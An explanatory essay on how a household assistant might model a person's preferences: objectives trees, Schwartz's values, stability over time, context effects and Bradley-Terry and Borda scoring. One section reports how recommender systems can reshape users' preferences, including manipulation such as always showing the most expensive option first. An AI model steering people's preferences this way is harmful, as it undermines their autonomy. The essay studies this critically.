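|---|---|---|
| Means to end | Why is that important? | How could you achieve it? |
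| General to specific | What more general objective is it an aspect of? | What do you mean by that? |

The questions don't cover strict priority or meta-preferences, so a system that uses this method has to look for those separately.

The analyst stops asking why something matters when the person answers that it just does. Where that happens depends on the decision. A summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* notes that an end in one decision is a means in another. If the assistant kept asking, most of Ruth's answers would probably lead to something like "a good life", which doesn't help in choosing between soup and curry. The stopping point also depends on the person. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) point out in *Generating Objectives* that some people study only to earn more, while others enjoy having the knowledge.

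An analyst can build the tree from the top, by dividing broad objectives into narrower ones, or from the bottom, by collecting specific objectives and grouping them. *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, by Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, says that a problem usually has many potentially good trees, and quotes Keeney's remark that building one is "much more art than science". It also gives a checklist for a good set of objectives, which should cover every important consequence, be short, count nothing twice, make sense to any interested reader, and let someone measure how well each option does on each objective. If the system adds up scores, the trade-off between any two objectives must also not depend on how well an option does on the others.

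It is hard to list all of one's objectives, even for a recent decision. Bond and colleagues asked 84 business students who had recently chosen a business school to list everything that mattered in that choice, and 62 completed the task correctly. On average, the students listed 7.4 objectives. When shown a master list of 28, they ticked an average of 13.6 as relevant to them, including 7.6 that they hadn't listed. When they ranked the objectives, 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the most important one.

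Marttunen and colleagues describe the opposite problem in environmental planning, where trees tend to grow too large. They explain that Bond and colleagues studied individuals working without help, whereas planners have to satisfy many groups, each with its own experts and indicators. Some groups also add objectives that favour the plan they already want. A household assistant will miss things if it relies on what Ruth volunteers, but it may build too large a tree if it adds a branch for everything in the log. Splitting an objective can also change its weight even when its content stays the same.

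### Ruth's tree

Suppose the assistant takes ten of Ruth's preferences and asks why each one matters to her.

| Preference | Ruth's answer | How the assistant stores it |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the cheaper grocer | "It saves £3." | Means to spending less |
| Stew that leaves enough for lunch | "I don't have to buy lunch, or queue for it." | Means to spending less and to having time for herself |
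| An omelette that takes ten minutes | "I get more of my evening." | Means to having time for herself |
| A taxi to the concert | "It gets me there sooner." | Means to having time for herself, for now |
| Grilled fish | "It tastes best." | Specific case of enjoying food and drink |
| Curry on Fridays | "I like it at the end of the week." | Specific case of enjoying food and drink, on Fridays |
| Mint tea after dinner | "I just went off coffee." | Specific case of enjoying food and drink |
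| Bach concerts | "I love hearing it live." | Specific case of enjoying music |
| No peanuts | "I'm allergic to them." | Strict rule that comes before everything else |
| Not craving chocolate at night | "I wish I didn't want it." | Meta-preference about chocolate |

The assistant then asks Ruth why each broader objective matters. For having time for herself, enjoying food and drink, and enjoying music, she answers "it just does". She wants to spend less so that she can avoid worrying about money. Freedom from worry is therefore the fundamental objective behind spending less, but it is hard to measure for a single dinner. The assistant can use spending in its place, as long as it doesn't score both.

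Asking "What do you mean by that?" helps when an answer is too vague to act on. Ruth says that time for herself means evenings with nothing planned, so an assistant that saved her ten minutes of cooking and then filled them with reminders would have misunderstood her. The same question might split "enjoying music" into Bach and jazz, but the difference is only worth storing if it affects what she books.

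Ruth's answers also show that a food can appear in several places. She enjoys chocolate, so it belongs under food and drink, but it is also the object of her wish. A single tree would allow only one of these positions. If chocolate appeared only under food and drink, the assistant would keep offering it, and if it appeared only under her wish, the assistant would have no record that she likes it.

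To check that the list is complete, the assistant can look for choices in the log that the objectives don't explain. Perhaps Ruth often cooks something elaborate when her sister visits, even though it takes more money and time, and the list doesn't include company. The assistant can also show her a list of things that matter to other people. Keeney suggests challenging people to double their own list, because they usually stop too early. A language model could draft all of this from the log, but Ruth would need to confirm that the reasons it gives are hers.

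### When one preference serves two ends

Leftover stew saves Ruth both money and time. In a tree, each item can have only one parent, so the software has to either ignore one of these reasons or place a copy of "leaves leftovers" under each objective. If it gives each copy the full value, it counts the same preference twice.

Suppose Ruth is choosing only between stew and fish, and everything except leftovers and taste cancels out. Not having to buy lunch is worth 4 points to her and skipping the queue is worth 2, so the leftovers are worth 6. The taste of the fish is worth 7. The difference is 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose fish about 73% of the time, close to the three times in four in her log.

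Now suppose the assistant asks Ruth how much leftovers matter to her. She says 6, because she is thinking of both the money and the queue. If the software enters 6 under both spending and time, the stew gets 12 points, and the model predicts she will choose fish less than 1% of the time. Keeney warns against the similar mistake of scoring means objectives alongside the fundamental objectives they serve. For example, if the assistant gave 6 points to leftovers, 4 to the money saved and 2 to the time saved, the total would again be 12.

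The solution is to store a network where "leaves leftovers" appears once, with a link to each goal it serves, and to award points only for the goals. If Ruth also hates throwing food away, avoiding waste is another goal, and it should get points only for what it adds beyond saving money and time. She may find it hard to separate these reasons when asked, so the assistant could compare how often she chooses dinners that leave leftovers when she has to buy lunch and when her employer provides it.

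### Schwartz's circle

Decision analysts build a new tree for each decision, whereas the psychologist Shalom Schwartz looked for broad values that people recognise everywhere. He arranged ten of them in a circle. In order, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Neighbouring values express similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Schwartz's *Understanding values* (i2Insights, 2022) describes two main oppositions, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between concern for others and self-enhancement. It also calls some narrower conflicts near-universal, such as the one between tradition and hedonism.

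Researchers derive the circle from questionnaires in which people rate how important each value is as a guide in their lives, or how much they resemble a person in a short description. They then use a statistical method called multidimensional scaling to map the values, placing them closer together when their ratings are more positively correlated across respondents. Findings from 82 countries support the theory. Schwartz and his colleagues later divided the circle into 19 narrower values and found support for this version among 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. The theory treats the circle as continuous, so the number of values is partly a matter of convenience.

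Schwartz also writes about a hierarchy of values, but he means an order of importance, which is closer to a priority ranking than to a value tree. This order doesn't imply that a person's top value always overrides the others. Individuals differ a good deal in which values they put first, but the average order is similar in most societies.

A tree can't easily represent opposition. For example, *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) arranges 158 value concepts in a four-level tree for testing language models, and places security and freedom in different top-level branches. This helps organize the concepts, but it doesn't record that security and freedom often conflict. On Schwartz's circle, evidence that someone values novelty is also weak evidence that they care less about tradition. If Ruth often tried new restaurants, the assistant could make a first guess about how she would react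 to a change in her routine.

It should only be a guess, because the circle is based on differences between people. People who rate stimulation highly tend to rate tradition lower than others do, but this doesn't show that Ruth's Friday curry conflicts with her taste for new music. The values are also too broad to decide most dinner choices. One person could be thrifty for security and another out of benevolence, because she is saving for her children, so the assistant would still have to ask for the reason.

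### Do overarching preferences guide choices?

A tree might describe preferences that guide Ruth's choices, or it might be a summary she composed because the assistant asked. One reason to favour the first view is that broad motives would explain why people's choices in different parts of life often seem to fit together. The European Social Survey (2023) makes this argument for asking about Schwartz's values. Surveys had usually asked about religion, politics and work separately, which gave a piecemeal picture, whereas a small set of basic motives should be relevant to all of them. This argument supports including the questions, but it doesn't show how much of people's behaviour the answers explain.

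People can also reason consistently with a hierarchy. In *Allocation of Importance in a Hierarchial Goal Structure* (*Management Science*), participants rated the importance of four policies for each of three company objectives, and the importance of each objective for an overall goal. They then judged several proposals for the company's future. A weighted additive model, which multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results, described their consistency fairly well, though not for every kind of judgement. The researchers supplied the hierarchy, so the experiment shows that people can use one, but not that they already have one in mind.

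The business students' results fit both views. On average, they had written down 3.6 of their five top-ranked objectives without help, so most of the important ones did come to mind, though they may have ranked some objectives highly because they had just written them down. A student who ticked "availability of electives" without having listed it might have cared about it all along and forgotten it, or it might just have sounded sensible when she read it. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) treat the omissions as a failure and look for its causes, which assumes that the objectives already existed.

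Armstrong's view that questions partly create the preferences they reveal is a reason to doubt that a preference tree copies something already in a person's head. He also notes that people's view of a moral choice can depend on the category they put it in. Similarly, the assistant might lead Ruth to see stew as a matter of thrift just by asking whether it is one. Another reason for doubt is that one problem can have several good trees. If Ruth built her tree from the top one month and from the bottom the next, and the two had different branches, it would be hard to claim that either was a copy.

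I think both views are probably right about different preferences. A system can test each preference by seeing what the person does when one way of satisfying it disappears. Suppose the cheaper grocer closes. If thrift guides Ruth's choices, she should look for another way to save, perhaps by buying cheaper brands or cooking stew more often. If "thrift" only summarised her past choices, she may go to the nearest shop and pay the extra £3 without looking for another saving. The assistant should then stop using thrift to predict her other choices and ask whether she simply liked the walk.

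## Testing whether a preference is stable over time

Ruth's reaction to the grocer's closing is informative only if she would otherwise have kept choosing as before. But people often answer the same question differently at different times, even when nothing relevant has happened in between. A single reversal may come from noise, a change in preference or a difference in context, and the log doesn't show which. If Ruth orders mint tea once after months of coffee, she may have gone off coffee or just pressed the wrong button.

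### What economists mean by "stationary"

So far, "stationary" has meant that a preference stays the same over time and across the contexts considered. Economists who study choices between earlier and later rewards use the word more narrowly. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse. Suppose someone can have $100 on one date or $104 a week later. An experimenter can put this choice to her in three ways:

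| Question | When she answers | Options |
|---|---|---|
| A | Today | $100 today, or $104 in one week |
| B | Today | $100 in four weeks, or $104 in five weeks |
| C | Four weeks from now | $100 that day, or $104 a week later |

- Stationarity means that A and B get the same answer. Only the amounts and the gap between the dates matter, not how far away both dates are.
- Time invariance means that A and C get the same answer. The calendar date on which she decides makes no difference.
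- Time consistency means that B and C get the same answer. She judges the same two payments in the same way from a distance and close up.

Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if A matches B and A matches C, then B matches C. Halevy proves this for all amounts and dates.

Asking the same question again a month later tests time invariance. An experimenter can test stationarity in one sitting, so the result doesn't show whether a preference lasts. Someone who always takes money today but is patient about next month violates stationarity, even if she has made the same choices every week for years.

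On Monday, Ruth would choose soup for dinner in three days and curry for dinner in four, so her preferences aren't stationary. If the assistant asks about "tonight", she says soup on Monday and curry on Friday, so they aren't time invariant either. They are time consistent, though, because on Monday she already wants curry for Friday, and on Friday she still does. *Time consistency and stationarity* uses an example about having wine on a particular day to argue that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

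Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia the three questions, with real money. In each of three lists, students chose between $100 and a series of amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and the amount at which a student switched to waiting measured their impatience. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 35% switched at the same amount in all three lists. Another 21% were only stationary, 13% only time consistent and 10% only time invariant, and the remaining 21% had none of these properties.

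So 64 of the 117 students switched at a different amount when they faced the same kind of choice four weeks later. If differences of $1 count as ties, the number falls to 50. Some of these differences may be noise, since nobody filled in the same list twice on the same day. Twenty-five students took every immediate payment in at least one of the lists that offered a payment that day, and only four of them were time invariant. Halevy thinks these 25 students may have been short of cash, in which case their circumstances had changed rather than how much they valued money.

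### Stable tastes or constructed preferences

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look to differences in prices and incomes to explain any difference in behaviour. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

The proposal depends on what people have tastes for. In Stigler and Becker's account, people don't directly want the goods they buy. They want things they produce for themselves from goods, time and skill, such as the enjoyment of music. If M is enjoyment, t is the time someone spends listening and S is her skill as a listener, then:

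$$M = M(t, S)$$

People get better at appreciating music as they listen to it, so each hour yields more enjoyment. Suppose an hour of Bach gives a beginner one unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener three. The experienced listener then needs only twenty minutes for each unit. She consumes more of this enjoyment because it takes her less time to get, and her taste for it hasn't changed.

Heroin works the other way round, because past use lowers the euphoria from each dose. Suppose a dose once gave one unit of euphoria and now gives half a unit. A user who cuts back from ten units to eight now needs sixteen doses instead of ten, so he takes more heroin but gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker explain fashion in a similar way. People want social distinction, and the clothes that provide it change.

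They accept that their thesis can't be proved directly and want readers to judge it by the predictions it yields. They object to the usual approach because someone who can appeal to a change in taste can explain anything. But an economist who can appeal to unobserved skills and costs has almost as much freedom, just as Herb could make any set of choices consistent by splitting Fiat in two. Their approach is most useful when the economist names a cost that someone can check. For example, coffee may have started to keep Ruth awake in March, so that she now loses an hour of sleep when she drinks it. If that is why she stopped, she should accept decaf when the assistant offers it. If she turns down the decaf as well, a change in taste is more likely.

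The claim that people have similar tastes has less support. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, tested Stigler and Becker's framework with an experiment that changed some people's opportunities at random. They measured attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence, and found considerable differences between people at any one time.

Psychologists raised the more basic objection that people may have no settled preference until someone asks. On this view, people often form a preference on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research, including the work of Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people like a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the odds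 are the same. The answer can also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

Choosing can also change preferences, as people often come to value the option they took more and the one they rejected less. According to the studies Kanwal and Tran cite, this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. If Ruth picks one of two unfamiliar soups at random and then grows fond of it, her later choices will match her first one, and the assistant will see a stable preference that didn't exist before it asked.

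If people have stable tastes, rewording a question should make no difference as long as prices and information stay the same. If people construct preferences, rewording should matter most for unfamiliar options, and answers should become more consistent with practice. To test whether Ruth had a preference all along, a system should therefore repeat some questions word for word and ask others in a different form, for example by asking her to rate two dinners she earlier chose between.

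### Asking the same question again

To separate noise from change, a system can ask a person each question twice in one session, with other questions in between, and again in a later session under the same conditions. People should rarely change their minds within a session, so differences between those first two answers are mostly noise. If answers differ more often between sessions than within them, the extra differences have another cause.

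Suppose that each answer has a probability e of being a slip, independently of the others. Two answers to the same question then differ if exactly one of them is a slip. Either the first is a slip and the second isn't, or the other way round, and each case has probability e(1 − e):

$$P(\text{answers differ}) = 2e(1-e)$$

If 10% of the pairs within a session differ, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.10, so the person's slip rate e is about 0.053, or roughly one in twenty answers. This is about half the rate at which the pairs differ, because either answer in a pair can be the slip.

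Now suppose that 18% of the pairs differ between sessions. It's tempting to subtract and conclude that 8% of her preferences reversed, but that is slightly too low, because a slip can also hide a reversal. Take 100 questions and suppose that her underlying preference reversed on ten of them. On the other 90, slips make 10% of the pairs differ, which gives nine. On the ten that reversed, the answers differ unless exactly one of them is a slip, so nine of those pairs differ as well. That makes 18 in total, so about 10% of her preferences reversed. If w is the share of pairs that differ within sessions and b the share that differ between them, the proportion r that reversed is:

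$$r = \frac{b - w}{1 - 2w} = \frac{0.18 - 0.10}{1 - 0.20} = 0.10$$

This calculation can go wrong because slips may be much more common on some questions than on others. If a person is indifferent on 20 questions out of 100 and answers them by tossing a coin each time, about ten of those pairs of answers will differ. If she never slips on the other 80, the total is again 10%, although a slip rate of 5% describes none of her answers. It helps to compare the rate for easy questions with the rate for hard ones. A reversal is also very hard to detect when the options are nearly equal, because the answers would have differed about half the time anyway.

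Memory causes the opposite error. If the person remembers her first answer and repeats it, her answers differ too rarely within a session, and the system mistakes ordinary noise for change. Tiredness that lasts a whole session has a similar effect, because it shifts both answers together. If she returns to her original answers in a third session, after she has slept, her preferences probably depended on her state and did not change.

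The method also needs a lot of questions. With 100 pairs of each kind, the gap of eight percentage points has a standard error of about five points, so it could easily be chance. The gap would reach two standard errors with about 150 pairs of each kind, but Ruth would probably switch the assistant off long before answering that many questions. The assistant could instead use choices she makes anyway, treating the weeknights of one week as a session and comparing them with a week in the following month. These are imperfect repeats, since someone who had stew on Tuesday may want something else on Wednesday.

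### Who should get the kidney?

The largest study of this design described here, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), gave members of the public a moral choice between two imagined patients who need a kidney when only one is available. Eight facts described each patient, including how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they would gain, how much they drank before diagnosis, and how long they had been waiting. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions, and the results cover only them. The sessions were about two days apart on average, so all five took a little over a week.

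Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. In the two easiest of these six, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each patient.

The researchers define response stability as the share of times that a person gave their own most common answer to a repeated comparison:

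$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their most common answer}}{\text{times the comparison appeared}}$$

They report that people changed their answers about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often on harder comparisons. This figure appears to be the share of answers that differ from a person's usual answer to the same comparison. If that share is 20%, any two of the person's answers to that comparison will differ about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The measure also understates how inconsistent people are. Someone who answered the same comparison ten times by tossing a coin would depart from their own majority answer only about 38% of the time, so 20% is more than halfway to pure chance.

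Because this measure pools repeats from the same session with repeats from different sessions, it can't separate noise from changes in preference. Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals weren't just random, because they were more common when the comparison was difficult, when the person used more of the eight facts, and when they took longer to decide. But a fixed preference with noise would also produce the link with difficulty. In a Bradley–Terry model, the closer the scores of two options are, the more often a person's choices between them will vary, even if the scores never change.

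Their other measure addresses change more directly. For each person, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on the 60 answers from one session and another on the answers from a different session. They then gave both models 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often the two agreed. Model stability is the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

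If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.35 divided by 0.5, or 0.7. Sixty noisy answers are too few to estimate precisely how someone weighs eight facts, so even a person whose preferences never changed would score below 1. But agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which sampling error alone wouldn't explain. The correlation was only −0.12, so preferences drifted little on average over the days the study covered.

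The researchers split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Repeated answers | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They made the same shift, from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many facts, in much the same way |
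| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many facts but changed how much each one counted |

A median split puts about half the participants on each side whatever the data look like, so the 153 people in the last row are not evidence that 38% of the population has unstable moral views. The correlation of 0.65 between the two measures is more informative.

People with unstable preferences were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry rule, and tested it on choices left out of its training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was only five points for a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers together, but in every group this model made more errors than the individual networks.

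Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone's answers to a comparison vary 20% of the time at random, no model can predict more than 80% of them. Errors that grow with time are better evidence that preferences have changed. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for people unstable on both measures grew significantly in three cases out of four. For models trained on the first session, the error estimated by regression soon after training was already about 24% for this group, compared with 14% for people stable on both measures.

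### Considered or just tired?

Many participants used fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have thought about the problem, decided what mattered and ignored the rest, in which case a system should learn from their later answers. Or they may have become tired or bored and looked only at the most important line, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices would look the same either way. The people who kept using many facts are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may think a decision about someone's life deserves attention to every detail.

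Observing more choices wouldn't settle this. In 2018, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a related result. As *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) summarises it, nobody can learn both how rational a person is and what she prefers from her behaviour alone without making normative assumptions, such as what counts as a mistake. A designer who assumes that tired answers are mistakes will learn different preferences from the same log than one who assumes they are honest.

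The study also has practical limits. The patients were imaginary, the participants weren't doctors, and nobody knows how much their views would change over a year. Most participants who passed the attention checks dropped out before the third session, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious than those who left.

### Choosing a response

A designer who believes that people really change their minds can give recent choices more weight. Keswani and colleagues cite a training method by Son and colleagues (2024) that does this for language models, and *AdaHome* did something similar for smart homes. This leaves the system with less evidence to average over. Suppose each dinner counts for 10% less than the one after it. However long the log gets, it never provides more information than about 19 equally weighted dinners, but after a real change the new choices outweigh all the old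 ones within seven dinners. If each dinner counts for only 1% less than the next, the limit rises to about 199 dinners, but the new choices take 69 dinners to outweigh the old ones.

A designer who thinks the preference is fixed and the variation is noise can train the system to tolerate some wrong answers. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) have a method of this kind for language models. This is sensible when the unusual answers are scattered through the log, but after a real change the system may treat the new preference as a run of errors. If Ruth had coffee on sixty evenings and then tea on thirty, a system that assumes one fixed preference will infer that she prefers coffee.

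Which of these methods is better depends on why the answers vary, and Keswani and colleagues note that neither method identifies the reason. They recommend asking people for their reasons, or pointing out their inconsistencies and letting them respond. The assistant could ask Ruth, "You used to have coffee after dinner. Would you still like me to order it?" and might learn as much from her short answer as from a month of observations.

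However, people don't always describe their own choices accurately. Participants who finished all five sessions also scored how much each fact had influenced them. These scores differed most from the fitted models among the people with the most stable answers, though the differences between groups were only just significant. The researchers think these people used very few facts but reported that more had mattered. These participants may have been describing how they thought they ought to decide, or the simple models may have missed something.

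A more ambitious response is to model how the preference changes. Some work cited by Keswani and colleagues models a person as still learning what she likes, and aims to serve the preferences she will end up with. This would suit someone who has just moved to a new city and is trying its restaurants. It would work badly for someone whose choices change only because she is tired, since those changes don't lead to a settled preference.

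### When the system causes the change

All these methods assume that a person's preferences change for her own reasons, but a system that recommends things also influences what people come to like. Franklin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which preferences shape behaviour and behaviour creates new preferences. If the assistant suggests curry every Friday because Ruth had it twice, she may come to associate Fridays with curry, and her choices would then confirm the assistant's prediction.

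Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users as evidence that such influence is possible on a large scale. Changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. The experiment measured emotions rather than lasting preferences, so it supports only part of the argument.

Kanwal and Tran describe a mathematical framework that Carroll and colleagues (2024) developed for this problem. In the usual setup for training a system by trial and error, the system's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues make the reward function part of the state, so an action can also change how the person will judge later results. They show that different existing training methods favour the person's preferences from different times. Systems that learn from demonstrations favour the preferences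 she had at the start, those that learn from her ratings favour the ones she has after using the system, and typical recommender systems favour whatever holds her attention now.

None of these moments is obviously the right one. Suppose the assistant could introduce Ruth to opera. The evening would be a waste of money by her present tastes but wonderful by the tastes she would acquire. Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule under which the system may do only what is at least as good as doing nothing by all the reward functions. The opera fails this test because it is worse by her present tastes. Kanwal and Tran object that in practice the rule would often require the system to do nothing.

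Their own proposal accepts that systems will influence people and tries to limit how. They write x for the state of the world, θ for the person's preferences and b for her beliefs. All three change together, depending on the system's action a and on m, the way it presents information:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

The system should try to improve the person's wellbeing without setting her short-term wants against her longer-term values, making her factual beliefs less accurate, or closing off her options while it is unsure what she wants. She should also endorse the results when she looks back on them. This condition is weak on its own, because a system that persuaded Ruth to love expensive takeaways would have her approval afterwards.

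A limit on influence is meant to deal with such cases. It compares the person's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as a system that intervenes as little as possible. Suppose Ruth would order a takeaway on 10% of weeknights without the assistant's suggestions, but orders one on 14% in the first month with them and 18% in the second. The gaps are four and eight percentage points, or twelve in total. Kanwal and Tran would set one limit on the total and another on the gap at each step. They describe the second as a limit on the speed of change, but as they define it, it restricts the size of the gap. They haven't tested these limits on people, and they leave others to choose the baseline and how strict the limits should be.

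Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. They think people have preferences about how their preferences form, and that a system should respect these. For instance, Ruth might be glad if the assistant broadened her taste in music by playing her new things, but not if it made her less thrifty by always showing the most expensive dinner first. They also cite an argument against subliminal methods, which is that a person who doesn't know what process gave her a preference can't correctly understand why she has it. This argument suggests a useful test. If the assistant's influence would work only when hidden, the assistant probably shouldn't use it.

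Asking Ruth the same questions repeatedly can show that her preferences have changed, but not that the assistant changed them. To test that, its developer would need a comparison group, which it could create by switching off suggestions for a random set of households for two months, then asking everyone the same questions. Switching suggestions on and off from one evening to the next would be easier, but it would mostly measure whether people accept the suggestions they are shown. A lasting change in taste would also affect the evenings without suggestions, so comparing evenings could miss it.

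## Modelling preferences that depend on moment and place

Ruth's preference for curry on Fridays is context-dependent. To serve her well, the assistant has to find out which circumstances affect her choices, record them, and use them without splitting its data into subsets too small to learn from.

### Kinds of context

Five kinds of context commonly shift choices, and some are much easier to record than others.

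| Kind of context | Example | What the assistant can record |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily state | Ruth wants a bigger dinner after a run | Only what she reports, or clues such as a logged run |
| Time and place | She has curry on Fridays | The clock and her location |
| Company and social role | She cooks something elaborate when her sister visits | A calendar entry, if there is one |
| Wording | She accepts "slow-cooked lentils" more often than "lentil soup" | The exact text it showed her |
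| Other options | She picks a different restaurant when the list is longer | The list it showed her |

The assistant writes the descriptions and draws up the lists, so it can log the last two kinds completely. Company is harder, partly because it often coincides with time. If Ruth's sister always visits on Saturdays, the log can't show whether the elaborate dinners are due to the day or the visitor. To separate the two, the assistant would need to observe a Saturday without the sister or a Tuesday with her.

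The assistant also shouldn't treat every kind of context the same way. Ruth would agree that Friday is a reason to have curry, but probably not that a more flattering name is a reason to have the same soup. A model needs both the day and the name to predict her choices. When the assistant recommends dinners, though, it could remove the effect of wording by describing every dish in the same style.

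### When the list changes the choice

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the name for the Bradley–Terry assumption that a third option leaves the odds between two others unchanged. For any two lists S and T that both contain j and k:

$$\frac{P_S(j)}{P_S(k)} = \frac{P_T(j)}{P_T(k)}$$

The model's usual extension to more than two options gives each option a share proportional to e raised to its score, so adding a third option shrinks the shares of j and k by the same factor.

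Near-duplicates show why this can fail even for a sensible person. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to choose soup or curry, and the assistant adds a second curry that she can barely tell from the first. If all three dishes have equal scores, the model predicts that she will choose curry two nights in three. More plausibly, she would still have soup half the time and split the other nights between the two curries. The odds of soup against the first curry would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

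*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) defines context-independent preferences by a weaker condition. If someone ranks every dish on a menu and an observer then crosses out the sold-out dishes, each possible order of the remaining dishes must be as likely as if the person had seen only the shorter menu. A system that learns one long ranking and uses it to predict rankings of short lists relies on this condition.

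The attraction effect is a different kind of violation. Suppose Ruth is choosing between a four-star restaurant that delivers in 30 minutes and a three-star one that delivers in 15. The assistant adds a four-star restaurant that takes 45 minutes. This decoy is worse than the first restaurant, which has the same rating and delivers faster, but not clearly worse than the second. Adding it may lead more people to choose the first restaurant, even though no one has a reason to choose the decoy itself.

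Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto (1982) reported this effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They gave students choices in six product categories, including cars, restaurants and beer. Adding a decoy raised the share of the option it resembled by about nine percentage points on average. This result contradicts both the fixed odds above and most models of choice, in which an extra option can only take shares away from the others.

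Later researchers disputed how general the effect is. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it when numbers described every feature of a product, but usually not when people saw a photograph or tasted a drink. Yang and Lynn (2014) found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that year that the effect occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse and have no strong prior preference, and that many of the failed tests didn't meet these conditions. Both sides therefore expect presentation to matter. A delivery app that lists stars and minutes resembles the experiments that found the effect, so the assistant should at least store the whole list along with Ruth's choice.

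### What it costs to leave context out

Suppose the assistant records whether Ruth has a light or a heavy lunch, and 70% of the records come from workdays. On workdays she picks the light meal 90% of the time, and on rest days 10%. If the assistant pools the records, the overall share of light meals is:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

A pooled model always selects the light meal, because she chooses it more often, and matches 66% of her choices. A model given the type of day selects the light meal on workdays and the heavy one on rest days, and matches 90%. The two models do equally well on workdays, but on rest days the pooled model matches only 10% of her choices.

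The 66% figure also makes Ruth look as if she mildly prefers light meals, when on any given day she has a strong preference one way or the other. The pooled data would look the same for someone who chose the light meal two times in three, whatever the day.

The direct remedy is to let each option's score depend on the context, as a reward model does. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that represents the context as a list of numbers. In such a model, Ruth's light lunch would score 2.2 points more than her heavy one on workdays and 2.2 points less on rest days, whereas the pooled model has the same 0.66-point gap every day.

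### Hidden context and the Borda count

The lunch example has only two options, so the pooled model follows the majority. With three or more options, it can pick one that loses to another in direct comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define hidden context as anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model. Their examples include the day of the week, who is answering, and the standard they apply.

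They prove that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option. Leaving out comparisons of an option with itself, which doesn't affect the order, for n options this is:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

Suppose Ruth has two kinds of evening, and the assistant doesn't record which is which. On 60% of evenings she ranks soup first, stew second and curry third. On the other 40% she ranks stew first, curry second and soup third.

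| Dinner | Against soup | Against stew | Against curry | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Stew | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Curry | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Soup beats each of the other dinners 60% of the time, but stew has the highest Borda count because it always beats curry. If the assistant has seen each pair equally often, the fitted score for stew is about 0.3 higher than for soup. The model then predicts that Ruth will choose soup over stew 42% of the time, but she does so 60% of the time. The Borda count can reject an option that wins every direct comparison, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the method's known faults.

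Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that options with higher observed win rates end up with higher scores. The software adjusts the scores until each option's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, since otherwise changing that option's score would improve the fit. The result follows because an option's predicted win rate rises with its score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, unrestricted score for each option. With sparse data, or a neural network that has to score similar options similarly, the two win rates match only approximately.

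Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda favours options that are widely acceptable over options with strong support and strong opposition. This has some appeal for Ruth, because stew is never her last choice and soup is her last choice on 40% of evenings. But the assistant needs a compromise only because it has no information about what kind of evening it is. With that information, it could serve Ruth her first choice every time, soup on some evenings and stew on the others.

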